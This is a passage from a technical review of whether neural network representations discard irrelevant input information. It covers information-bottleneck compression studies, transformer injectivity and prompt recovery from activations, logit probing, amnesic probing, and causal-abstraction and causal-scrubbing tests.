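Binned estimates of information, by contrast, can fall when activations shrink. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, points out that shrinking all the activations by the same factor has the same effect as widening the bins. More inputs then share a bin, so the estimate can fall even though every input remains distinguishable. The estimate also falls if the activations for inputs of the same class move closer together. Geiger shows that estimators based on added noise depend on distance in a similar way, with noise size replacing bin width.

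A fall in binned information therefore suggests damping more than erasure. It doesn't prove damping, because the bins exist only in the analysis. The next layer receives the exact activations and may magnify a difference much smaller than a bin.

Goldfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by adding random noise to every hidden neuron during both training and use. This makes differences smaller than the noise hard for later layers to detect, and it gives mutual information a finite value that depends on the weights. Moderate noise did little harm. An MNIST classifier made about 50 errors on its validation images both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05. It made 86 errors at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5.

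One of their examples has a single noisy neuron and four inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and 3 belongs to the other. If the four are equally likely and the neuron's outputs are far apart compared with the noise, the output carries 2 bits of information about the input. If the three outputs of the first class cluster so tightly that the noise hides their differences, only two groups remain, with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, and this clustering reduces the information to about 0.81 bits.

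Goldfeld and colleagues found that mutual information in larger noisy networks fell in some cases but not others, and that its changes always followed the degree of clustering. Deterministic networks also formed clusters by class. This suggests that the 2017 experiments detected a real change in the representations, though not a loss of mutual information.

Clustering by class is relevant to shielding because it brings a network's representations of mugs photographed in different lighting closer together. But it does not erase information about the lighting if the remaining differences between those representations still encode it.

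Later experiments gave conflicting results on when estimated information falls. Of the 20 entries in Geiger's table of studies, 6 report compression, 5 report none and 9 have mixed results. Geiger judged the evidence that compression causes good performance on new data to be weaker than the evidence against it, and concluded that a representation does not need to be minimal. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) proves that limiting I(z;x) is one way to control a network's performance on new data, but not a necessary one.

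### Exact measurements in quantised networks

Lorenzen and colleagues removed the estimation problem by making the network itself discrete. Throughout training, they rounded each neuron's output to one of 256 values (8 bits) before passing it to the next layer. Later layers therefore receive only the rounded values, and counting those values gives the exact mutual information for the dataset.

Lorenzen and colleagues repeated the original 12-bit task 50 times with each activation function. In the tanh networks, the output layer and the last hidden layer went through a compression phase, while information in the other hidden layers stayed almost constant. In the ReLU networks, only the output layer compressed. Compression in the last hidden layer of the tanh networks is therefore real, at least when the network is quantised. But when they estimated information in ordinary tanh networks with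 30 bins, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had done, every layer appeared to compress.

The number of bins also changed the results for ReLU. With 100 bins, the estimates matched the finding of Saxe and colleagues. With 30, some later layers appeared to contain more information about the label than the earlier layers that supplied their input, which the data processing inequality rules out for true mutual information.

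They then trained a ReLU network on MNIST with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 neurons. It showed small compression phases after about 1,500 epochs, but the two-neuron layer limited its accuracy to around 90%. Networks with wider layers exceeded 95% accuracy. In all but their last layer, information about the input stayed at its maximum, even with 8-bit activations, so every training and test image remained distinct.

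These results count against the idea that ordinary training makes hidden layers erase irrelevant information, but they don't establish what happens in much larger networks. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2023) describes the earlier evidence for the two phases as partial and limited to tiny or special networks, and extends the analysis to a convolutional image network close to practical size.

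### Pre-training a language model

In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) looked for the two phases in large language models during pre-training. In this main stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Most of their results come from OLMo2, a family of models whose developers released copies saved at many points during pre-training.

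Binning every neuron separately would take too much memory in a model of this size, so Conklin and colleagues used a soft-entropy estimator, which assigns each activation vector partly to several bins.

1. Run the model on 10,000 texts from C4, a broad collection of web pages, and record the activation vector z at each layer and token position. Divide each vector by its length, so that only its direction remains.
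2. Choose 100 reference directions w₁, …, w₁₀₀ at random.
3. Compare z with each reference direction, using the cosine of the angle between them, and convert the results into 100 probabilities: pᵢ = exp(cos(z,wᵢ)/ε) / Σⱼ exp(cos(z,wⱼ)/ε). The constant ε determines how strongly the nearest directions dominate. Conklin and colleagues adjust it for the number of dimensions, so that models of different widths are comparable.
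4. Average these probabilities over all positions in a layer and calculate the entropy of the result. Divide by the largest possible entropy, log 100, and average over the layers to get H(z), which lies between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat step 4 using only the positions with a particular input label x, such as the token "dog". Average over the labels, weighted by how often each occurs, to get H(z|x). The estimate is I(z;x) = H(z) − H(z|x).

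Suppose, for example, that there are only two reference directions and two equally common tokens, "cat" and "dog". If every "cat" vector goes to the first direction and every "dog" vector to the second, H(z) is 1 and H(z|x) is 0, so the estimate is 1. If each token's vectors split evenly between the two directions, both entropies are 1, so the estimate is 0.

The same procedure with the following token as the label gives I(z;y). In OLMo2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, I(z;y) rose early in pre-training. Then, for most of pre-training, I(z;x) fell slowly while I(z;y) stayed roughly level. This second phase began as the model's prediction error started to level off. The pattern held with 50 reference directions instead of 100, and with two other text collections.

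The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase, but afterwards its ratio of I(z;y) to I(z;x) fluctuated and slowly worsened. SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from another family, also failed to compress much. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model must be a certain size to compress data of a given complexity.

Size cannot be the only factor, though, because a third family, Pythia, shows the opposite pattern. Its 1.4-billion-parameter model went through both phases, while its 6.9-billion-parameter model was still gaining information about the input late in training. Both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model. Conklin and colleagues think the larger Pythia model was undertrained. If so, compression depends on the amount of training data as well as on model size,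 and 7 billion parameters is not a general threshold.

They also compared the information in 47 finished models from six families with the models' average scores on six benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and instruction following. Models with less information about the current token tended to score higher (a rank correlation of −0.38). Information about the next token alone was almost unrelated to the scores (0.08), but the ratio I(z;y)/I(z;x) correlated positively with them (0.52). The ratio did not predict results on the instruction-following benchmark (0.07).

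The strongest correlation, 0.76, was instead with how much information the activations contained about whether human raters had preferred or rejected a response. Which information a model keeps may therefore matter more than how much it keeps. But Conklin and colleagues point out that the preferred responses were often more relevant or correct, so this measure may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise good answers. Models in the same family also share data and training methods, so the 47 cases are not fully independent. None of the correlations shows that compression causes better performance.

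### What counts as forgetting in these measurements

The estimator in *Learning Is Forgetting* cannot establish that models lose information about their input, although the title suggests that they do. Like binning, it gives similar values to nearby vectors, so it measures how the vectors cluster by direction. Conklin and colleagues say that it does not recover the true entropy and is meant for comparisons on a fixed sample of text. Dividing each vector by its length prevents shrinking activations from looking like compression, but it also discards whatever the length encodes, which may include how common a word is.

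The main results also label each activation vector with only the current token, although a vector in these experiments can depend on up to 512 tokens. With these labels, I(z;x) would fall if the vectors for "sofa" and "couch" moved together, which might mean that the model was discarding an irrelevant choice of wording. It would also fall if the vectors for "sofa" spread out because the model was distinguishing more of the contexts in which the word appears, and therefore keeping more information about its input.

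Conklin and colleagues partly address this by using sequences of two, three or four tokens as labels. The two phases still appear, although I(z;y) falls along with I(z;x) when the sequences are longer. Four-token sequences are already so rare in the sample that the estimates are noisy, and longer ones are too rare to use.

Conklin and colleagues' claim that models approach "optimal" compression depends on a simplified bound. The information bottleneck curve gives the most information a representation can have about y for each amount it has about x. They could calculate this curve only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, so they used the line I(z;y) = I(z;x) instead. The true curve may lie below this line.

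The line is guaranteed to be an upper limit only if z depends on the following text through x alone. When x is a single token, this condition fails because z also depends on earlier tokens that help predict what comes next. The ratio is therefore useful for comparing models, but a value near 1 doesn't prove that a model has kept only what it needs.

Finally, averaging over layers hides where any change takes place. The same fall in the average could come from a large change in a few layers or a small change in all of them. The average therefore can't show whether irrelevant variation stops at a particular point in the network, which is what someone looking for an internal interface wants to know.

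### Invariance to the network's own parameters

In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) distinguish two meanings of "compression". It can mean that a representation depends less on the detailed state of the network's units, or that networks with different internal settings arrive at similar representations.

Rajpal and Goodman used a reservoir, a recurrent network of 500 units whose random connections stay fixed. A trained layer reduces the reservoir's activity to 10 numbers, which a simple readout uses to predict the next input in a sequence generated by a chaotic system, such as the Lorenz equations. In each of 20 repetitions, they varied the reservoir's settings, such as the strength of its input, in 100 ways.

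The first measure, Λ, compares how much the learned representation and the raw reservoir activity each reveal about a network's settings. It is 1 if the representation reveals nothing about them. Λ rose from about 0.78 to 0.96 during training, and half of the rise had happened by about epoch 8. The second measure, Ψ, compares how well the representation and the individual units each predict the representation's future. Ψ fell at first and then recovered, but it was only halfway through its recovery around epoch 40.

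Λ still rose to about 0.85 in control networks trained to predict a time-shuffled sequence or one unrelated to the input, but Ψ never recovered. Much of the early invariance to a network's settings therefore develops even when there is nothing useful to learn, whereas the later changes require a task with real structure in time.

Shielding needs a different kind of invariance. Λ compares networks with one another, and Rajpal and Goodman note that it does not measure the robustness of any single network. It also summarises each representation by how much information the representation holds about the true state of the chaotic system. Two networks could hold the same amount in quite different formats, and both could still respond to every irrelevant detail of their input.

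## How much irrelevant information survives in trained models?

A network can keep every detail of its input until the last step and still classify images well. Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *i-RevNet* with a classifier built from invertible layers. Each layer splits its activations into two halves, a and b, and outputs b together with a + F(b), where F is a small ordinary network. Anyone with the output can compute F(b) and subtract it to recover a, even if F itself loses information. Only the final step, which reduces the activations to one score per class, discards anything. Information about the lighting in a photograph of a mug therefore survives in every layer before that step.

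Nobody designs ordinary language models to be invertible, but in principle they keep all of their input too.

### Why two prompts almost never collide

Two different prompts produce identical activations in a transformer only if their vectors happen to differ in exactly the way that some component ignores. One common form of normalisation, for example, subtracts the average of a vector's entries, so adding 5 to every entry makes no difference to the result. But a model with a finite vocabulary and a limited context length can only receive a finite number of prompts, so such a component need not make any two of them identical.

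Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this almost never happens in decoder-only transformers, the type that processes text from left to right. Let r(s;θ) be the vector at the last position of the final layer, for prompt s and weights θ. Suppose the weights start at random values from a continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution, and then go through any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. With probability 1,

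r(s;θ) ≠ r(s′;θ) for all prompts s ≠ s′.

In other words, the map from prompts to vectors is injective: it never sends two different inputs to the same value.

The proof uses real-analytic functions, which equal a convergent power series near every point. Exponentials, polynomials and smooth activation functions such as tanh are all real-analytic, and combining them gives another real-analytic function. A transformer made of such parts is therefore a real-analytic function of its weights. For a fixed pair of prompts, so is the squared distance between their vectors,

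h(θ) = ‖r(s;θ) − r(s′;θ)‖².

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. This can fail for functions that are not real-analytic, such as ReLU, which is zero for every negative input but not for positive ones.

One choice of weights that separates the two prompts is enough to show that h is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token, switching off the layers makes the final vector just that token's initial vector plus a marker of its position. If they differ earlier, an attention head can be set to copy information from the first position where they differ. The weights that make this pair collide therefore have no volume. Because there are finitely many pairs, the weights that make at least one pair collide also have no volume, and random starting weights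 have probability 0 of being among them.

Gradient descent cannot cause a collision by moving a whole region of starting weights onto this thin set. Each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η is the step size. At almost every θ, this step is reversible within a small neighbourhood, so it can stretch or bend that neighbourhood but cannot flatten it to zero volume. The weights therefore still have a continuous distribution after each step, whichever data batches training uses.

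The theorem has exceptions. If two tokens have the same initial vector, swapping one for the other changes nothing. Non-analytic activation functions and quantisation can also produce collisions. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, notes that the argument about training treats weights as real numbers with unlimited digits. Computers store only a few digits, and real training often includes operations the proof does not cover, such as clipping large gradients.

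Within this idealisation, a transformer loses no information about its prompt. If the last vector determines the whole prompt, it also determines the prompt's wording, language and spelling mistakes. The full residual stream at every layer determines them too, because the last vector is a function of it.

Irrelevant information can survive even in a model's output. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, extend the theorem to the probabilities that a model gives to its possible responses. They show that two different system prompts (standing instructions to the model) almost never produce exactly the same probabilities. In one experiment, they used the system prompt to tell a model to love a particular animal, then gave it only the unrelated task of continuing number sequences. From 10,000 of these responses, their search method reconstructed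 a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts.

If even the output retains the whole prompt in this sense, we can't use exact injectivity to determine whether a network shields its later layers from irrelevant variation. It is more useful to measure how large the surviving differences are and how easily a later layer could read them.

### Searching for collisions and recovering text

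Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and Python code, and compared the last-position vectors of every pair, about 5 billion in all. They counted two vectors as colliding if they were within 10⁻⁶ of each other, and found no collisions at any layer of any model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

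A harder test added every token in the vocabulary to the end of each of the 10 prompts with the closest vectors, then compared the results. It again found no collisions, in more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B. These are still a tiny fraction of all possible prompt pairs, since Gemma's single-token prompts alone form over 34 billion.

Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits produced no collisions either. In the three models compared with their full-precision versions, the smallest distance in the final layer grew by a factor of 1.5 to 5.2.

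Nikolaou and colleagues then recovered prompts from activations. These models process text from left to right, so the vector at the first position depends only on the first token, and one can run the model on different tokens until one reproduces that vector. With the first token known, the same procedure gives the second, and so on. A prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of |V| takes at most T × |V| trials. Their algorithm, SIPIT, uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly from GPT-2 Small, including the tenth that were random strings of tokens. The average time was 28 seconds, compared with more than an hour when the algorithm tried tokens in random order.

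A different search method did less well on the same kind of model. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, gradually adjust an artificial token vector until it reproduces the activations at a position, then look for a real token nearby. This recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly when they checked up to 2,000 nearby tokens at each position, and 97.5% when they checked up to 10,000 and doubled the maximum number of adjustment steps. Most of the errors were common function words, whose initial vectors lie close to those of many other tokens. The method recovered words that carry more content almost perfectly. SIPIT recovered every prompt in a direct comparison, so the search method caused these failures.

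Both methods need the vectors from every position. Having all of them makes recovering the prompt much easier, because each position's residual stream starts from its own token. SIPIT cannot recover a prompt from the last vector alone, although the theorem implies that this vector is enough to identify the prompt.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, attempted this harder task. Using 640,000 Wikipedia passages, they trained a small network, called an adapter, to convert a last-position vector into inputs for a second language model, which then reconstructs the text. For 16-token passages, the reconstructions contained roughly half of the original words, with overlap scores from 0.45 to 0.64 depending on the models. Performance collapsed when they trained the adapter on vectors paired with unrelated texts, so the reconstructions relied on information in the vectors and not just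 on which sentences are likely in Wikipedia.

The reconstructions preserved a passage's topic better than its details. One passage introduced a list of 18 films submitted for the foreign-language award at the 37th Academy Awards. Its reconstruction described the right kind of list, but gave the number of films as 14 and the ceremony as the 80th. Longer passages were also harder to reconstruct. In Llama-3.1-8B, word overlap fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token passages.

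A reconstruction gives only a lower limit on what the vector contains, so this result doesn't show that the model has lost half of the words. Zhao and colleagues got better results each time they added training data, although the gains were shrinking. The result does suggest that a later layer with only this vector as input could extract the topic more easily than the exact wording.

### How injectivity and compression can both hold

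Language models can be injective even though soft-entropy estimates from pre-training suggest that they compress their input. Injectivity requires only that different inputs get different representations, however small the difference, while the estimates register only fairly large differences.

Suppose a representation is a single number, z = c + εw, where c is 0 or 1 depending on a prompt's content and w is 0 or 1 depending on its wording. Early in training, ε is 0.4, and the four possible prompts have the values 0, 0.4, 1 and 1.4. Later, ε is 0.001, and the values are 0, 0.001, 1 and 1.001. If the prompts are equally likely, z contains 2 bits of information about which prompt was given at both times. But an estimate that sorts z into bins 0.1 wide falls from 2 bits to 1, because prompts that differ only in wording now share a bin.

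A later layer could still recover the wording, but a little noise would be enough to hide it.

Von Strauss makes this precise using the margin m, the smallest distance between the representations of any two prompts in a set. If a disturbance moves every representation by less than m/2, no two can become identical. A disturbance of m/2 can make the closest pair identical by moving both to their midpoint. In the example, the margin falls from 0.4 to 0.001, so the limit below which no disturbance can make two representations identical falls from 0.2 to 0.0005.

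Rounding each of d activations to the nearest multiple of δ moves the vector by at most √d·δ/2, so it cannot cause a collision if δ < m/√d, where m is the margin. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations at each position, so any rounding step smaller than 1/64 of the margin avoids collisions.

Von Strauss tested this on Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using film reviews and web text. There were no collisions at the models' normal precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits. After rounding to 4 bits (16 levels), 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in deeper layers.

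The 4-bit result needs some caution. Von Strauss rounded copies of the activations after the model had run, so the model's later layers still received the precise values. The rounding also used a single step size for each layer, based on the largest activation, so one extreme activation could make the rounding very coarse for all the others.

The distance between two prompts' representations, divided by the number of tokens that differ, was smaller for longer prompts, at least among the pairs where this ratio was lowest. Von Strauss interprets this as a sign that models contract differences more strongly in long contexts. However, the estimates came from random pairs of texts, which differ at most positions, so longer pairs have more differing tokens. This alone would lower the ratio even if the distances stayed the same.

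### Yes-or-no questions about images

A linear probe gives a more practical measure of what survives, because it finds only information that a later layer could extract with a weighted sum. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, used such probes on three vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They asked each model to say in one word whether an image contained a particular object, such as a blue sphere. The answer needs only one bit, so nearly everything else in the image is irrelevant.

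Fedzechkina and colleagues used two sets of images, one of everyday photographs and one of computer-generated scenes. Each scene contained three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders, in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. They trained probes to predict properties of the object in the question, called the target, and of the other objects. Some probes received the residual stream, and others received logits, the scores a model gives each token in its vocabulary before converting them into probabilities. The top two logits belong to "yes" and "no".

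For the computer-generated scenes, the table shows how often the probes identified the target's colour and their average error in counting the background objects. Guessing gets the colour right 12% of the time and the count wrong by 2.00 objects on average. L is the number of layers in the model, between 33 and 41.

| Input to the probe | Colour, Qwen3-VL-8B | Colour, LLaVA-7B | Colour, Llama-3.2-11B | Count error, Qwen3-VL-8B | Count error, LLaVA-7B | Count error, Llama-3.2-11B |
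|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream (best layer) | 85% | 81% | 78% | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Top 2 logits | 14% | 14% | 14% | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| Logits for all variants of "yes" and "no" | 36% | 41% | 29% | 1.67 | 1.63 | 1.65 |
| Top L logits | 84% | 78% | 60% | 1.51 | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Top 15L logits | 85% | 81% | 78% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The two logits that decide the answer contain almost no information about the colour and little about the background. But in two of the three models, the logits of a few dozen other tokens, which the model will hardly ever choose, reveal the colour almost as well as the residual stream does. Recovering information about the background takes several hundred logits, and even then the count is less accurate.

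The colour results overstate how much the models retain about the image, because many questions name the colour and a probe can get "blue" from the question. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore separated properties that the question named from those it did not, such as the sphere's size when the question mentioned only its colour. The unnamed properties were harder to predict, but the probes still beat chance using the logits for the variants of "yes" and "no", and did well with about L/2 logits.

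Some of their conclusions are stronger than their results. They say the residual stream predicts everything about the scene, except the target's position, with near-ceiling accuracy. But when the probes had to judge which colours, shapes, materials and sizes were present among the background objects, their accuracy ranged from 56% to 87%, depending on the property and the model, compared with 50% for guessing. With the top two logits, accuracy was exactly 50% on all four properties.

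They also write that the top two logits predict image noise with high accuracy. But these logits reduced the squared error in predicting the amount of noise only from 1.00 to about 0.78, and predicted the type of noise correctly in 37% to 51% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing. Noise is also relevant to the answer, because enough of it makes the models switch from "yes" to "no".

The pattern was similar in everyday photographs. When the question was about something else, probes on the residual stream were 93% to 94% accurate at detecting whether the photograph contained a person. Accuracy was at chance (50%) when the probes used only the top two logits, but at least 90% when they used several hundred.

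As in the invertible classifier, most of the irrelevant information disappears only when the model reduces its activations to the few numbers that determine the answer. A linear probe performs at chance on those numbers, but they could still contain irrelevant information that a linear probe can't find. The residual stream results don't show whether any layer uses the information that survives.

Ordinary users can access some of this information because several companies' interfaces show the 20 highest logits for each token. Probes given only these logits still identified the target's colour in 36% to 56% of cases when they used the largest set of tokens. On two tasks that Fedzechkina and colleagues examined more closely, 100 training examples were enough for probes to beat chance.

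### A network that copies its input

In a 2017 study, Orhan and Ma trained a network to combine two noisy cues, froze its hidden layer and connected it to a larger network with a third cue. The larger network combined all three almost optimally. This tests only sufficiency, meaning whether the hidden layer keeps enough information about the first two cues. It doesn't establish that the layer passes on a summary of those cues and their reliability, as the result seemed to show. In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel show that a "copycat" network, whose hidden layer repeats its inputs, also passes the test.

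The same objection applies to any attempt to identify an internal interface by moving a module into a new network. Success shows that the module's output contains enough information, but the receiving network alone may be separating that information from the rest.

Kalburge and Lengyel therefore trained two kinds of probe on each hidden layer. A posterior probe predicts the posterior, the probability of each possible value of the hidden quantity given the inputs. An input decoder is trained to reconstruct the inputs. If a layer has kept only the information needed to work out the posterior, the posterior probe should do well and the input decoder should do badly. They call this approach the functional information bottleneck because it replaces mutual information with what trained decoders can extract.

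In the cue-combination task, two groups of 50 simulated neurons responded to the same stimulus, and each group's activity served as one cue. The overall strength of each group's response varied from trial to trial, much as image contrast does. A network with 200 hidden neurons had to estimate the stimulus from these 100 activity values, although four numbers would have been enough to specify the posterior.

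The posterior probes did well on the trained networks, but in most conditions the input decoders could also reconstruct the inputs about as well from these networks as from the copycat. The result was similar when each group responded to a different stimulus and the network had to estimate the sum of the stimuli. Training had rearranged the inputs into a form that suited the task, but had removed little of the irrelevant variation.

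One exception came from networks that Kalburge and Lengyel trained only on weak responses and tested on stronger ones. These networks first learned to represent the posterior well, then gradually lost information about their inputs, including relevant information. By the end, the hidden layer still indicated the most likely stimulus but no longer indicated how the uncertainty varied from trial to trial. Forcing compression by using fewer hidden neurons, as few as six, also made the estimates worse.

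The training loss doesn't explain why input information survived in the cue-combination networks. The loss rewarded only a single best estimate, so it didn't directly train the networks to represent the whole posterior, but a single estimate requires even less of the input than the posterior does.

The second main task was Kalman filtering, or tracking a changing quantity from a series of noisy measurements. The optimal method keeps a running estimate and updates it after each measurement, giving more weight to more reliable ones, so it doesn't need to store past measurements. Kalburge and Lengyel trained recurrent networks with 13 hidden neurons on sequences of 40 measurements, with a noise level that varied between sequences. The copycat in this task stored the latest 13 measurements.

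These networks discarded some of their input, especially older measurements, but less than the optimal method does. Probes recovered the posterior considerably less well from these networks than from the copycat, even though the networks tracked the quantity accurately. During training, the hidden layer came to reveal more about past measurements and less about the posterior, the opposite of what the information bottleneck would favour. Even with the hidden layer reduced to five neurons, too few to store all the measurements an accurate estimate depends on, the networks did not learn a minimal representation.

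## How can one tell whether later layers use what a representation contains?

A successful probe shows only that information is available in a representation, not that later layers use it. To test whether they do, a researcher has to change the representation and see whether the output changes.

### Where probes and causal effects come apart

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version, every training sentence had its main verb in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still distinguished past from present tense in new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was almost the same for networks trained on the same number of ordinary sentence pairs.

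Much of this information came from word vectors that an earlier model had learned from other text. When the word vectors were initialized randomly, probe accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, again regardless of whether tense could help with the task. Ravichander and colleagues also used an artificial task in which the network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted an irrelevant "c" into half of the strings at random, and probes detected it well above chance. Smaller hidden layers encoded the "c" less well, but accuracy on the task did not fall.

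These experiments establish that networks encode properties that training didn't reward them for using, but not that later layers ignore those properties. If a network is trained only on past-tense sentences, training doesn't reward it for ignoring tense either, so its answers might change on present-tense sentences.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether a model uses information by removing it from BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until new linear probes did no better than guessing the most common value. BERT then predicted words from what was left. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

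| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest value | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
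| Part of speech (fine) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could easily find phrase boundaries, but deleting the boundary information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion. The last row is weak evidence about grammar, though, because BERT has only 768 directions at each position, and deleting 738 random ones did nearly as much damage as deleting the selected ones.

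The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the inputs. In these runs, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, deleting phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and deleting phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Random deletions lowered it slightly less, to 57.5% and 57.3%. Whether later layers use a piece of information may therefore depend on the kind of input.

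Deletion can also remove more than intended. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original procedure with two more precise ones in three cases. In two of them, random deletions with the original procedure did more damage than targeted ones, so the damage from targeted deletion was not evidence that the model used the property. With the more precise procedures, random deletions did not do more damage than targeted ones in any of the three cases.

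Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states, one slowly and one quickly. On Sudoku, linear probes on either state detected with about 88% accuracy whether a cell broke a rule. Deleting the directions those probes used had little effect on the solutions, no more than deleting random directions did.

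This null result is weaker than it looks, because their formula deletes only one direction per probe and the puzzle network may still have had the same information along other directions. Elazar and colleagues had to delete at least 22 directions before a yes-or-no property became unreadable.

Rodrigues and Kang's maze experiments are more convincing. At the last step, probes could predict from either state whether the network's path was valid (96% for the slow state and 92% for the fast one). But from the fourth step onward, replacing the fast state with the one from a different maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while replacing the slow state had little effect until the last step. The probe results did not reveal this difference.

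### The causal test

One can test whether later layers use a nuisance variable by replacing its value in the representation with the value from another input. This has an advantage over deleting the value, because the network actually produces the replacement.

1. Fix the task and a family of nuisances, such as naming objects under changes of lighting.
2. Choose a cut, so that the later layers have no other access to the input. Divide the representation there into a part b that supposedly carries only the nuisance, and a part a that carries everything the task needs.
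3. Take two inputs that differ only in the nuisance, such as the same mug at noon and at night.
4. Run the network on both and record b for the night photograph.
5. Run the network on the noon photograph again, but replace b with the recorded value before the later layers run.
6. Measure how much the output changes, and repeat with many pairs.

If the later layers don't use the lighting information, replacing b should leave the output the same. Replacing the whole representation would only show whether the later layers respond to the lighting at all.

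A stricter version takes b from a photograph of a dog at night. The answer should still be "mug". If it moves towards "dog", b also contains information about the object, and the division in step 2 was wrong.

The test also needs a swap that should change the output. For example, if the value of a from a photograph of a dog at noon is put into the run on the mug, the answer should become "dog". Without this check, a representation that later layers never use would pass, since no swap would affect the output. Another control swaps random parts of the same size as b.

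How one measures the output matters too. If the probability of "mug" drops from 99% to 60%, the label stays the same but the later layers have responded to the lighting. A tiny but consistent change would suggest that the lighting's effect is weakened but not eliminated. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the results of such swaps can depend on both the measure and how the researcher alters the input. They also distinguish causal relevance from causal role, since a change in output shows that a part matters but not what it computes.

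### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction makes precise what a successful set of swaps establishes. It compares a network L with a simpler algorithm H whose variables have a clear meaning. A map τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and a map ω translates each intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. H is an abstraction of L if, for every permitted intervention i,

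τ(result of running L with i) = result of running H with ω(i).

To claim that a representation shields later computation from a nuisance is to claim that the network matches an algorithm with no variable for that nuisance. The two match if intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with a hand-built network. The input is two pairs of bits, and the output should be 1 if the bits match in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second pair does, and it compares the two.

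For a first pair (x₁, x₂), the network's first hidden layer computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Equal bits give (0, 0), the pair (1, 0) gives (1, 0), and the pair (0, 1) gives (0, 1). A probe on this layer could identify which of two unequal bits is the 1, although the task doesn't require that information. But the next layer uses only the sum of the two numbers. Replacing (1, 0) with (0, 1) never changes the output, while replacing it with (0, 0) always does, so the network passes both halves of the causal test.

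Trained networks rarely fit an algorithm perfectly. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) describe interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. For shielding, it is better to report this accuracy separately for swaps that change only the nuisance and swaps that should change the output. If 90% of the swaps change only the nuisance, a network that never responds to any swap would score 90% overall.

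### Causal scrubbing

The causal test swaps one chosen part at a time. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a procedure that replaces everything a hypothesis permits at once. The hypothesis says which activations matter for some behaviour and what each one represents. The procedure works backwards from the output, replacing activations in two ways:

- If the hypothesis calls an activation irrelevant, it takes the value from a random input.
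- If the hypothesis says that an activation represents some feature, it takes the value from a random input with the same value of that feature.

Suppose a network receives three numbers, and the hypothesis is that activation A represents whether the first number is greater than 3. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's value on one input can replace its value on the other. The procedure then makes similar replacements for whatever A depends on. If the hypothesis is right, the network's average performance should stay about the same.

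Researchers might hypothesize that only the object's identity matters to the mug classifier after layer 20. To test this, they would replace the whole representation at layer 20 with one from a random photograph of another mug. This varies lighting, background, camera angle and anything else that differs between mug photographs, including factors nobody has listed.

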